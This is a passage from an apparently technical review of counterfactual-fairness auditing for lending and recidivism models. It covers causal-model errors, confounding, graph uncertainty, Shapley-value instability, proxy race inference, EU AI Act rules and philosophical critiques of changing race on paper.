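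- Level 2 adds an unobserved cause, which they call knowledge. Knowledge is independent of race and sex, and all three affect the earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades. A student's record gives only a probability distribution for her knowledge, so she has many possible twins.
- Level 3 is the remainder method described earlier, which assumes that the unexplained part of each score is independent of race and sex. If a student's earlier grades are 0.3 above what the equation predicts for her race and sex, her twin's are 0.3 above what it predicts for the twin. She has exactly one twin.

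The level 2 predictor had a root mean squared error of 0.929, compared with 0.918 for the level 3 predictor. These errors measure how well each predicts first-year grades, so they are not evidence that the level 3 twins are more accurate.

To audit ordinary predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the level 2 model was true and used it to generate students, first with their actual race and sex and then with one of these changed. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex had almost no effect. They attribute this to the fitted weights, which were similar for men and women (0.93 and 1.06 for earlier grades, and 1.1 for both sexes for exam scores). The result for sex therefore depends on those weights being accurate, and if the causal model underestimated how sex affects the scores, the audit would miss the resulting unfairness.

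### When the causal model is wrong

Suppose the auditor in the running example believes that belonging to group 1 raises X by 1, when it actually raises X by 2. The inferred U is then 3 − 1 = 2, and the twin becomes (0, 2). The compensating model scores the applicant 1 and this twin 2, so this model appears to penalize her by 1 point even though it is fair. The blind model scores them 3 and 2, so the auditor reports an effect of 1 when the true effect is 2.

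For a model w_A·A + w_X·X, the reported total effect of A is w_A + w_X·b, where b is the assumed effect of A on X. Any error in b is therefore multiplied by w_X. Suppose the auditor assumes b = 1 when the true value is 2. A lender who knew this could use the model X − A, which would pass the audit with a reported effect of 0 although its true effect is 1.

The same data are compatible with very different twins:

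| Causal assumption | Twin of (1, 3) | Blind: X | Direct: A + X | Compensating: X − 2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raises X by 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A raises X by 1, and a common cause explains the rest of the gap | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A does not affect X, and neighborhood explains the whole gap | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| X is U in group 0 and 2 − U in group 1 | (0, −1) | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The direct model favors the applicant for belonging to group 1 under all four assumptions, so an auditor could report that with some confidence. The compensating model's effect ranges from −2 to 2, so the auditor can't tell whether group membership helps or hurts the applicant.

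An auditor can detect some mistakes. If the auditor assumes that U is independent of A, an effect of 1 contradicts the data, because subtracting 1 from X in group 1 leaves values of 0 and 2, while the values in group 0 are −1 and 1. Kusner and colleagues point out that under this kind of independence, a predictor that uses only the inferred background variables must satisfy demographic parity, which the auditor can test.

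A common cause of A and X would explain the difference in U, so the test can't rule out the second and third assumptions in the table. An experiment that assigned A at random could rule them out, but nobody can run one for race, and such an experiment still would not rule out the last assumption. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable. They recommend treating any assumption that can't be settled by testing as a conjecture open to revision.

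An auditor can also check whether the results are consistent with each other. If A shares no causes with the other features, the average difference between one group's scores and their twins' scores must equal the gap between the two groups' mean scores. Mahajan makes this assumption in *CausalFairnessInAction*, a software library from Amazon, in an audit of a model that predicts law-school grades from race, sex, earlier grades and exam scores. White students' predicted grades averaged 0.978 higher than Black students', but the counterfactual fairness score, based on the twins, was only 0.001. If that score is an average over students, it should have been about 0.98, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Mahajan instead concludes that the model is counterfactually fair and that individual and group fairness can differ, which is true but doesn't explain the mismatch under this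 assumption.

Random errors in the twins are less damaging than an error in b, because they partly average out over many people, whereas an error in b shifts every twin in the same direction. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests predictors that output a set of possible answers, after adding random noise to the background variables. On several datasets, including the law-school data, the methods designed for counterfactual fairness still treated people and their twins more alike than the standard method did, at every noise level.

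### What unmeasured confounding does

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) examines a causal model in which race affects earlier grades, and both affect exam scores. The usual calculation assumes that the errors in the equations for grades and exam scores are independent. But if an unrecorded factor, such as family income, raises both grades and exam scores, the errors are correlated.

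Kilbertus and colleagues first build a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the errors are independent. They then choose a correlation between the errors, refit the equations with it, and use them to generate each student's "true" twin. Unfairness is the average squared difference between the predictions for students and their twins. They repeat this for many correlations because the data don't determine the correct one, and leave experts to judge which are plausible.

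On the law-school data, unfairness jumped as the correlation moved away from zero, increased slowly as the correlation went from about 0.1 to 0.9, and then rose again. The researchers suspect that a slight misspecification caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. A second test used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organization. An algorithm searched for the most harmful combination of correlations among the three errors, and the pattern was similar.

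In both tests, the fair predictor scored better than ordinary predictors that did or didn't use race, whatever the correlation. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, for the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured the distance from the fair predictor's output rather than the difference between a student's prediction and her twin's.

Correlated errors can also leave the twins unchanged. Suppose grades are G = 2A + ε and exam scores are L = G + ε + η, where ε is a shared influence, η affects only the exam, and both are independent of A. A regression of L on G and A gives

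L = 2G − 2A + η.

This doubles the true effect of grades and adds a direct effect of A that does not exist. The two mistakes cancel in the full twin, where changing A from 1 to 0 lowers G by 2 and the fitted equation changes L by −4 + 2 = −2, which is correct. But an auditor who used a path-specific twin to exempt the path through grades would find a direct effect of −2 on exam scores instead of 0.

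The same cancellation occurs for any correlation if the equations are linear and the auditor uses ordinary regression. The unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured must therefore come from something this linear version lacks, such as the polynomial terms in their equations or the penalties on large weights. A common cause of A and the features, like the neighborhood in the running example, does change the full twin. Their experiments correlate only the features' errors, so they don't include such a cause.

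### Auditing over a set of plausible graphs

An auditor who doesn't know the causal graph can try many. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs for ten variables, so Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, let an algorithm propose them:

1. State what is known, for example that a criminal record cannot affect a person's race.
2. Resample the training data, usually 100 times, and run an algorithm on each sample that searches for graphs compatible with the data.
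3. Keep every graph that fits equally well. If A and C are independent once B is known, for example, A may affect C through B, C may affect A through B, or B may affect both.
4. Fit equations to each graph, compute everyone's twin, and count how many people would receive a different decision.

The result is an average switch rate and an interval that covers 95 percent of the graphs.

In a simulation, they audited a logistic regression that used two features, X₁ and X₂, and did not receive A. They counted how many people with a negative prediction had a twin with a positive one:

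| Restriction on the graphs | Average switch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| X₁ and X₂ cannot affect A | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| A cannot directly affect X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

Each restriction narrows the interval, but the resulting intervals don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. An interval's width measures how much the answer varies among the graphs an auditor allows, not whether the restriction is true.

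Valério and colleagues then used the COMPAS data to train three classifiers that predict reoffending without using race. (They did not audit the COMPAS scores themselves.) They assumed that race, age and sex do not affect one another and that no other feature affects them, which left 352 graphs. These are the percentages of people whose prediction would change, with intervals in brackets:

| Classifier | White defendants, from not reoffending to reoffending | Black defendants, from reoffending to not reoffending |
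|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.5 (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1 (37.4 to 41.7) |
| Random forest | 42.2 (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2 (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8 (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2 (28.2 to 28.2) |

The rates are high, and the result is plausible if race affects criminal records. But an interval of zero width cannot capture all the uncertainty. The method assumes there are no hidden variables and uses one set of linear equations for each graph.

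In the running example, suppose the auditor assumes that nothing is hidden and that X cannot affect A. The only graph that then explains the gap in X has an arrow from A to X. The auditor would estimate that A has an effect of 2 on X and declare the compensating model fair, with no uncertainty. But if neighborhood caused the gap, A's true effect on the model's output would be −2.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes two newer methods. Singh and co-authors weight each graph by how well it fits the data, while Chikahara learns a coarser graph whose nodes are clusters of variables. Weighting by fit still can't separate graphs that fit equally well.

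### Bounds when the data do not determine the answer

Even if the auditor knows the causal graph, the data may be consistent with a range of answers. Suppose A shares no causes with any other variable, and a lender accepts 90 percent of each group. At most 10 percent of people would be accepted only if they were in group 0, and at most 10 percent only if they were in group 1, so group membership changes the decision for between 0 and 20 percent of people. If the lender accepts half of each group, the range is 0 to 100 percent, and collecting more data will not narrow it.

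*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* computes such ranges for larger graphs, including graphs with hidden common causes. Each recorded variable must have a finite number of values. Hidden variables need not, but the paper proves that a limited number of hidden states is enough to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure. For four binary variables that all share hidden causes, 17 states are enough.

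The algorithm assigns each person a hidden state that is compatible with her record, then updates the equations and the probabilities of the states to match. Each round produces one complete causal model that could have generated the data, and one value of the fairness measure. In the COMPAS study, the algorithm discarded the first 2,000 rounds and used the next 4,000. The middle 95 percent of their values formed the interval.

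The study examined how race (Black or not), age (over 30 or not) and sex relate to a COMPAS score above 5. It divided each gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The figures are in percentage points:

| Effect on the probability of a high score | 95 percent interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Race, spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 | 4.2 |
| Being under 30, direct | 3.3 to 45.1 | 41.8 |
| Being over 30, indirect | −11.1 to −3.5 | 7.6 |
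| Age, spurious | −26.1 to 31.6 | 57.7 |
| Being male, indirect | −2.0 to 16.6 | 18.5 |
| Sex, spurious | −12.8 to 15.2 | 28.1 |

(For the spurious effect of age, the paper's text gives a width of 41.7 points, which does not match its table.)

The interval for race is narrow because the graph, which the researchers built using a discovery algorithm and their own judgement, has no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore exactly zero, and the spurious effect must equal the whole gap of 25.4 points, which anyone can calculate from the group averages. The paper concludes that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but any score would satisfy it under this graph.

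Plečko and Bareinboim allowed race to affect prior offenses, and attributed 13.7 points of a 17.5-point gap to direct and indirect effects. They grouped defendants slightly differently, but the main disagreement is over the graph. The algorithm can pool the results for several graphs, which would usually widen the interval, but the COMPAS study used only one for each attribute. The study warns that another discovery algorithm might have produced a different graph. It also argues that a spurious effect can still be unfair, because a scoring program might use something like zip code to discriminate.

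For sex, the study also estimated effects for people with particular records, which is closer to Kusner and colleagues' definition. If a woman with a misdemeanor charge and at most two prior offenses had been a man, her probability of a high score would have been 7.9 to 47.4 percentage points higher. For a woman with a felony charge and more than two prior offenses, it would have been 2.0 to 40.8 percentage points lower. These effects go in opposite directions, so they would partly cancel in an average over all women.

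These intervals do not cover every model compatible with the data. Which models the algorithm samples most often depends partly on its initial assumptions about how likely different hidden states and equations are. For an approximate worst case, the paper suggests using the smallest and largest sampled values instead of the middle 95 percent.

### Matching people with the other group

Some methods avoid causal graphs by using real people from the other group in place of counterfactual twins. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) recommends optimal transport, which matches members of the two groups so that the total difference between matched people, usually measured as the squared distance between their features, is as small as possible. Everyone in both groups must be matched, and one person may be split among several matches.

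In the running example, members of group 1 have X equal to 1 or 3, and members of group 0 have −1 or 1. Pairing 3 with 1 and 1 with −1 gives a total squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8. Pairing 3 with −1 and 1 with 1 gives 4² + 0² = 16. Optimal transport with squared distance therefore uses the first pairing, which matches everyone with their true counterfactual twin. With plain distance, both pairings would total 4, so either would be optimal.

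Nearest-neighbor matching lets several people share a match. Both kinds of people in group 1 are closest to (0, 1), which is the true twin of only one of them:

| | True twin | Optimal transport | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match for (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Match for (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blind model, average effect in group 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compensating model, average effect in group 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

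Nearest-neighbor matching pairs similar people, which removes part of the difference that A caused. Here its average errors are the same as those of the auditor who believed that A raises X by 1.

Optimal transport with squared distance finds the true twins under three conditions:

- If the members of one group had belonged to the other, their features would have had the same distribution as that group's features do now. This holds if A has no common causes with the features.
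- Each person has only one possible twin.
- The change from person to twin has a particular mathematical form (the gradient of a convex function). With one feature, this means that people keep their rank, so someone at the 80th percentile of her group would be at the 80th percentile of the other. With several features, it is enough that changing groups adds the same amounts to everyone's features, as in the linear models that De Lara and colleagues discuss.

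We can't tell from the data whether these conditions hold. If neighborhood causes the gap in X, the first condition fails, but optimal transport still pairs (1, 3) with (0, 1) and reports an effect of 2 for the blind model, although the true effect is 0. If X is U in group 0 and 2 − U in group 1, people's ranks reverse, and optimal transport wrongly reports no effect for the compensating model. Silva's objection to scoring students by their position within their group applies here too.

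The choice of pairing doesn't affect the average over a whole group, because every pairing that uses both groups in full gives the same average difference, the demographic parity gap in means. Giving both people in each matched pair the same score therefore guarantees demographic parity, but it guarantees counterfactual fairness only if each person's match is their true counterfactual. De Lara and colleagues mention the extreme case of pairing people at random, which meets their formal definition of a counterfactual model but is useless for individuals. Random pairing is equivalent to using the whole opposite group as the reference.

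An auditor can use any of these pairings in a Shapley calculation. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) draws values for the absent features from references weighted by their probability of being matched with the person. A single reference and a fixed background dataset are special cases. The paper aims to find the fewest changes that would alter a decision, so it uses "counterfactuals" in the same sense as Albini and colleagues. The formula would work equally well with twins, but it can't correct a bad match.

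FairSHAP, the method that Zhu, Bian and You use to edit training data, matches each person with someone in the other group by nearest neighbor or optimal transport. The nearest-neighbor version matches only people with the same recorded outcome, such as two people who both reoffended. A person's true counterfactual twin might have had a different outcome, so this rule can exclude the twin even if she is in the data.

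Good matches still help reduce how much the model's output changes when only A changes. On COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute, the average change was 0.088 before any edits. It was 0.090 after replacing some values with those of random people, 0.072 after replacing randomly chosen values with those of each person's match, and 0.063 when Shapley values determined which ones to replace. Matching alone thus achieved almost two thirds of the improvement. But the measure holds all other features fixed, so it captures only the model's direct use of sex. A defendant's counterfactual twin could still receive a very different score.

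## How far do sampling error, limited access and missing data weaken an audit?

Even an auditor who has chosen the right reference distribution usually works with only a sample of it, because each extra reference person adds to the computation. A different sample would give somewhat different attributions. An attribution against a distribution is an average of single comparisons, so the usual formula for the error of an average applies. Merrick and Taly give this 95 percent confidence interval:

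φ̄ ± 1.96 · s / √N

Here N is the number of references, φ̄ is the average of the feature's N single-reference attributions, and s is their standard deviation. The auditor already has the N attributions, so computing the interval requires no more model runs. When a model has many features, the software also has to sample the orders in which it adds them. The same formula covers the error from sampling both references and orders if the auditor draws new random orders for each reference.

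In the bicycle-rental model, 100 random references gave an attribution of −10 for the hour of the day, with an interval from −36 to 15, and 8 for whether it was a working day, with an interval from −1 to 12. Both intervals include zero, so the auditor would not know the sign of either attribution. With the full test set as references, the intervals ran from 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and from 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day. The hour's interval became a tenth as wide, which takes about 100 times as many references.

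A sample of 100 is nonetheless common. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that SHAP's official tutorials and documentation widely use this size, and Merrick and Taly noted that KernelSHAP raised a warning if a user supplied more.

Small samples are a particular problem for protected attributes, because only references from another group contribute to the attribution. In the men-only hiring model, a man's attribution for being male is the share of women among his references. If 10 percent of applicants are women, 100 references typically give an interval of about 0.04 to 0.16. If only 1 percent are women, more than a third of 100-reference samples contain no women. In those samples, the estimated attribution is 0 with an interval of zero width, so a model that decides on sex alone appears to ignore sex. An auditor can prevent this by sampling each group separately and weighting the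 groups by their population shares.

Averaging over many applicants doesn't reduce the error from sampling references if they all share the same references. If the references' average score is 0.2 too high, the total of each applicant's Shapley values is 0.2 too low, and so is the average of those totals.

A flipped copy or a unique counterfactual twin is a single row, so it has no sampling error. The twin can still be wrong if the causal model is wrong, and an interval for sampling error does not measure that.

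### Running the same software twice

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* explained each prediction five times, each time with a different sample of 100 references. For one applicant in the German Credit data, whom the model confidently rejected, one run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three most important features. Another run ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

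How often this happens depends on the data. On a set of 45,000 borrowers called Give Me Some Credit, a neural network's leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs for the same person. Choosing more representative references reduced this to 32.0 percent. On German Credit and a small diabetes dataset, the usual leading feature kept first place in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. (The software's random choice of feature sets may have caused some of the variation.)

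The attributions changed much less than the rankings. When several features have similar attributions, a small change can reorder them. Reporting that race is "among the top three features" is therefore less reliable than reporting the size of its attribution with an interval.

Replacing the sample with a set of cluster centers that summarize the data can make results more consistent. Repeated runs then produced similar results, but on Give Me Some Credit those results were often wrong. In 78 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data by more than the study's benchmark. The cluster centers are a different reference distribution, so the Shapley values computed with them measure influence against a different baseline.

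### Retraining the model

Attributions also change when a lender retrains the same kind of model with a different random seed. In the same study, retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the references on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

Correlated features make this worse. If two features carry nearly the same information, chance differences in training can determine which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in such cases no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem when the two features have equal effects on the outcome and equivalent positions in the causal graph.

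An audit for proxies can give different results when the model is retrained. Suppose zip code and income are correlated and about equally important in a lender's model. Zip code might be the third most important feature in one version and the eighth in the next, so an audit of a single version would pick the more important of the two essentially at random. The recommended approach is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features can't be separated. To distinguish a difference in importance Δ from a tie, an auditor needs at least σ²/(8Δ²) models, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference across models.

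The average is useful for judging a training procedure, but a lender usually scores applicants with one model, and the attributions for that model can be correct even if retraining would change them. Suppose training puts all the weight on either zip code or income. If race affects both features equally, the total effect against a counterfactual twin is the same for both models, and only the breakdown by feature differs. If race affects zip code but not income, only the income model is counterfactually fair, so audits of the two models should disagree. An auditor should test the model the lender actually uses, and test again after the lender retrains it.

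### Encoding age and race

The way a lender records a feature can matter as much as the random seed. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied models that predict income and public health insurance from US census data. For one person, age was the most important feature when it was recorded in years. When the researchers grouped age into 12 equal ranges without changing the model, it fell to fifth.

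Grouping values removes differences between people from the data. A 30-year-old differs in age from almost every reference person when age is recorded in years, but if it is recorded only as "under 50", many reference people have the same value and contribute nothing to age's attribution.

In a second set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each encoding, and age's rank moved by as many as 20 places for some people. When they kept one racial category and merged all the others, race's average attribution fell in every version they tested. Some of these changes reflect real differences between the models, because a model that receives less detail about age or race has less to use. To tell a change in the model from a change in how the data is described, an auditor needs to see the data as the lender collected it and the steps that turned it into model inputs.

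Models often receive race as several yes-or-no columns, one per category. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of these columns to get race's total. But if the software fills in each column separately, it can create a record with two mutually exclusive categories. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* avoids this by swapping race as a single feature.

### Rows that describe nobody

Impossible people also arise when every feature has a sensible encoding. Suppose a model in the running example matches the compensating model, X − 2A, on all four real kinds of applicant. Training data can't determine its output, c, for the impossible row (0, 3).

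For our applicant, with A = 1 and X = 3, the attributions against her twin are

A: −(1 + c)/2 and X: (1 + c)/2.

The compensating formula has c = 3, which gives −2 and 2. Another model could give every real applicant the same score as this formula but have c = −1, which gives 0 and 0. The two values sum to 0 for every c, because the sum depends only on the scores of the applicant and her twin, who are both possible people. The test of counterfactual fairness is therefore reliable here, but the breakdown by input is not. The direct effect, 1 − c, could take any value, because the flipped copy is the impossible row.

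*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes discarding unrealistic rows. Its value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S) and X in Z],

where Z is the region that contains realistic people. This protects the attributions from arbitrary outputs elsewhere, but it can give credit to an attribute the model ignores. If we intervene only on the inputs of the blind model, fixing A = 1 makes X = −1 unrealistic. Discarding those rows raises the average score from 1 to 5/3, and our applicant's A gets a credit of 1/3.

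### What analysts do with the explanations

People who read an attribution may become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports an experiment in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. They saw the model's score for every case and, for some cases, an explanation based on one of eight value functions. The analysis covered 3,735 reviews and adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience.

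These odds ratios compare each kind of explanation with no explanation, so 1 means no difference:

| Explanation | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Nearby inputs with a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Average row as the reference | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |

The first three increases in confidence are statistically significant. None of the eight kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy.

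The software used fast approximations of the attributions. For conditional values, the approximation picked the same leading feature as a much longer calculation only 63 percent of the time, and for nearby inputs with a different decision, only 53 percent. Those were the two lowest of the eight rates, yet these explanations raised participants' confidence the most. Participants were judging risk rather than looking for discrimination, so an auditor might be more careful. Still, the result is a reason to state the uncertainty in the report, since readers may not suspect it.

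### What different kinds of access allow

An outside auditor may receive only a list of scores, or may be able to submit rows to the model and see what it returns (query access). This limits which comparisons are possible:

| Access | Comparisons the auditor can make | Still unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, with each person's features and group | Totals against the opposite group, matched members of it, or the whole population | Marginal breakdown by input; flipped copies and twins, unless the data contain such people |
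| The same data plus query access | All of the above with a breakdown by input, and flipped copies | Counterfactual twins |
| The same, plus training data and a causal model | Counterfactual and path-specific twins | Proof that the causal model is right |

An auditor who has only recorded predictions can subtract one score from another but can't score a mixed row. Cohort Shapley provides a breakdown from recorded predictions, but it gives conditional credit. In the running example, every applicant's twin has the same values as some real applicant, so an auditor who knew the equation for X could look up the twin's score. With dozens of features, an exact match would be rare.

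Query access removes that obstacle, though a full breakdown can take a lot of computation. With 1,024 sets of features and 100 references, the software may score about 100,000 rows per applicant. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, one run of this kind for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Computing the total against a twin takes two queries, one for the applicant and one for the twin. If a lender limits the number of queries, the auditor can check totals for many people first and then request breakdowns for those with large totals.

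An auditor who has the training data can estimate the equations of a causal model, retrain the lender's model with other seeds, and check which rows are realistic. But the training data may be a poor source of references, because a lender sees repayment only for applicants it accepted and its data may omit those it rejected. An attribution against those data would then compare an applicant with past borrowers instead of with other applicants.

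A party who supplies the reference sample can distort the result, so the auditor should draw it.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

All the comparisons in the table assume that the auditor knows each person's group. Wang and colleagues point out that without this information, an auditor cannot directly apply measures of either group fairness or counterfactual fairness.

When A is missing from the data, an auditor can still run one test if the model accepts A as an input. The auditor submits the same row with each value of A and compares the scores. But a lender that never recorded race probably has a model that doesn't use race as an input, and such a model passes this test automatically.

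For the other tests, an auditor can try to guess race from names and addresses. Wang and colleagues warn that a poor guess can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Both can happen with the same guesses. Suppose two groups are the same size, and three quarters of group 1 but one quarter of group 0 live in the north of a city. The auditor assumes that everyone in the north belongs to group 1, and is right 75 percent of the time.

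One lender accepts everyone in the north and nobody else. Another accepts three quarters of group 1 and one quarter of group 0, wherever they live. Both lenders' acceptance rates are 50 percentage points higher for group 1 than for group 0.

| Method | Gap for the lender that uses address | Gap for the other lender |
|---|---|---|
| True groups | 50 points | 50 points |
| Guessed groups | 100 points | 25 points |
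| Weights based on the probability of each group | 50 points | 12.5 points |

Guessing doubles the first gap, because the auditor infers race from the same address that the lender uses. It halves the second, because each guessed group contains people from both real groups. A more careful auditor could count each person in the north as three quarters a member of group 1 and one quarter a member of group 0. This gives the correct gap for the first lender but increases the error for the second. The auditor therefore can't determine the size or direction of the error in the gap from the overall accuracy of the guesses. A sample of people who state their own race would let the auditor check whether the guesses are wrong more often among people with high or low scores.

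Wrong guesses about group membership do more damage in comparisons with counterfactual twins. In the running example, a person with A = 1 and X = 1 has the twin (0, −1), so belonging to group 1 raises her score in the blind model by 2. If the auditor guesses that she belongs to group 0, the inferred U becomes 1 instead of −1, and the twin becomes (1, 3). The auditor would then conclude that her group membership lowers her score by 2.

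### What the EU AI Act permits

European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and religious beliefs. Sex and age are not among them, so an audit by sex or age needs only the ordinary legal basis for using personal data.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed special-category data to detect and correct bias. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the rule and moved the permission to Article 4a. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act's general clause on data protection now also refers to Article 4a.

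Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, explains that providers of high-risk systems may still use such data only exceptionally, when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only if synthetic or anonymized data would not suffice. The provider must also limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security, and delete the data after correcting the bias. The amendments extend the permission to others, including deployers, the organizations that use AI systems.

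A bank in the EU could therefore have a legal basis for using applicants' ethnic origin in a bias audit, but it would first have to show that it couldn't do the audit without those data. Article 4a does not oblige applicants to disclose their ethnicity, so the bank might still have records for only some of them. The permission applies to providers and deployers, so an independent auditor would probably have to work on behalf of one of them.

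The duties that would make many companies look for bias have been delayed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers credit scoring of individuals, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In December 2026, a lender can already rely on the permission to use sensitive data, but the Act's high-risk rules do not yet require it to examine its data for bias.

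## Does changing a person's race or sex on paper measure what discrimination law prohibits?

An auditor who knew everyone's race and had unlimited access to the model would still have to decide what it means to change someone's race. We have treated A as a variable that an auditor can change while the person's other attributes either stay the same or change in response. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that race and sex don't work like this, and that changing them on paper may not measure discrimination.

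### Race and sex as more than a switch

Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which we can alter while leaving the others alone. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that this assumption fails for social categories, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is. Similarly, hydrogen atoms are part of what makes a molecule water, whereas a rock that causes a window to break exists independently of the window.

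Their main illustration is religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". An individual Catholic can stay home on Sundays. But if every Catholic began attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead, modularity would imply that Catholicism was otherwise the same religion, with the same effects as before.

They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions figures, where analysts hold the choice of department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. They compare sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational, and perhaps unkind, but rejecting someone for her sex is a distinctive kind of wrong because sex, unlike earlobe shape, influences which careers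 people consider suitable for themselves. The graph separates these patterns from the direct effect by classing them as indirect effects, although they are what makes the direct effect objectionable.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applies this reasoning to race. She defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Identifying it therefore requires an account of what the category consists of and a theory of fair treatment, and no experiment can supply either. She accepts that experiments that vary the names on résumés can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiments isolate the effect of race.

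Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which world a counterfactual claim refers to. Take the claim that if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission. On one standard philosophical account, this is true if she is admitted in the worlds most similar to ours where she isn't Latina. But similarity is vague. Most people accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world with a nuclear holocaust is much less like ours than one in which the button didn't work. For Nora, the most similar world could be one where only her application form differs, or one where she grew up in a different family and went to a different school.

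A causal model is supposed to specify what changes when a person's race changes. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that someone has to choose the model's variables and arrows, and that people with different views of society will choose differently. They also repeat the mistake of reading counterfactual fairness as changing race while holding all else constant. The correct definition holds constant only the things that don't depend on race, but their question about how we know which things those are still applies.

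### What this does to the counterfactual twin

The lender's model uses the default rate at an applicant's college. If race consists only of appearance and ancestry, the college is at most an effect of race, and a copy of the applicant's record with race flipped makes sense. But on the philosopher Paul Taylor's account, race also includes a person's position in social conditions such as employment and housing. If college is one of those conditions, flipping the recorded race changes only part of the applicant's race, and it is unclear what the "direct effect" is an effect of.

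The full twin seems safer because the college changes in either case, whether it is an effect of race or part of it. But it is hard to know what the college should change to. In the running example, we gave the applicant's twin the same U, which assumes that U is a trait independent of her group. If X partly makes up group membership, X = 2A + U may describe the data correctly without describing how group membership produces X. Nothing then determines whether someone who is one point above her group's average would also be one point above the average in the other group.

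We had a similar problem when X could be either 2A + U or an equation that reverses people's ranks. There, one equation was true and the auditor couldn't find out which. But on the constitutive view, there is no fact about what her X would have been, so better data or a better algorithm for discovering graphs would not help. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't discuss Shapley values, but this seems to follow from their argument.

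Whatever theory of race is correct, an auditor can test whether a lender's model returns a different score when only the race field changes. The objection concerns whether we can call any difference in score the effect of the applicant's race.

### Perceptions and signals

A common reply is that nobody needs to change an applicant's race. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that the relevant cause is the decision-maker's perception of race. An experimenter can change that perception by changing a cue in the file, and the applicant's education and work history stay the same because they came before the decision-maker formed it.

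Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because we would still need to say what people perceive when they perceive race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) develops the point using psychological research. In one study it cites, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. Other studies found that distinctively Black names trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records.

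If those beliefs are part of perceiving someone's race, a researcher who controls for class and criminal record removes part of the effect they meant to measure. The researcher may have a good reason, such as believing that only people with the same record are entitled to the same treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't object to such judgements, but they want researchers to state and defend them. An auditor who matches applicants on income makes the same kind of judgement.

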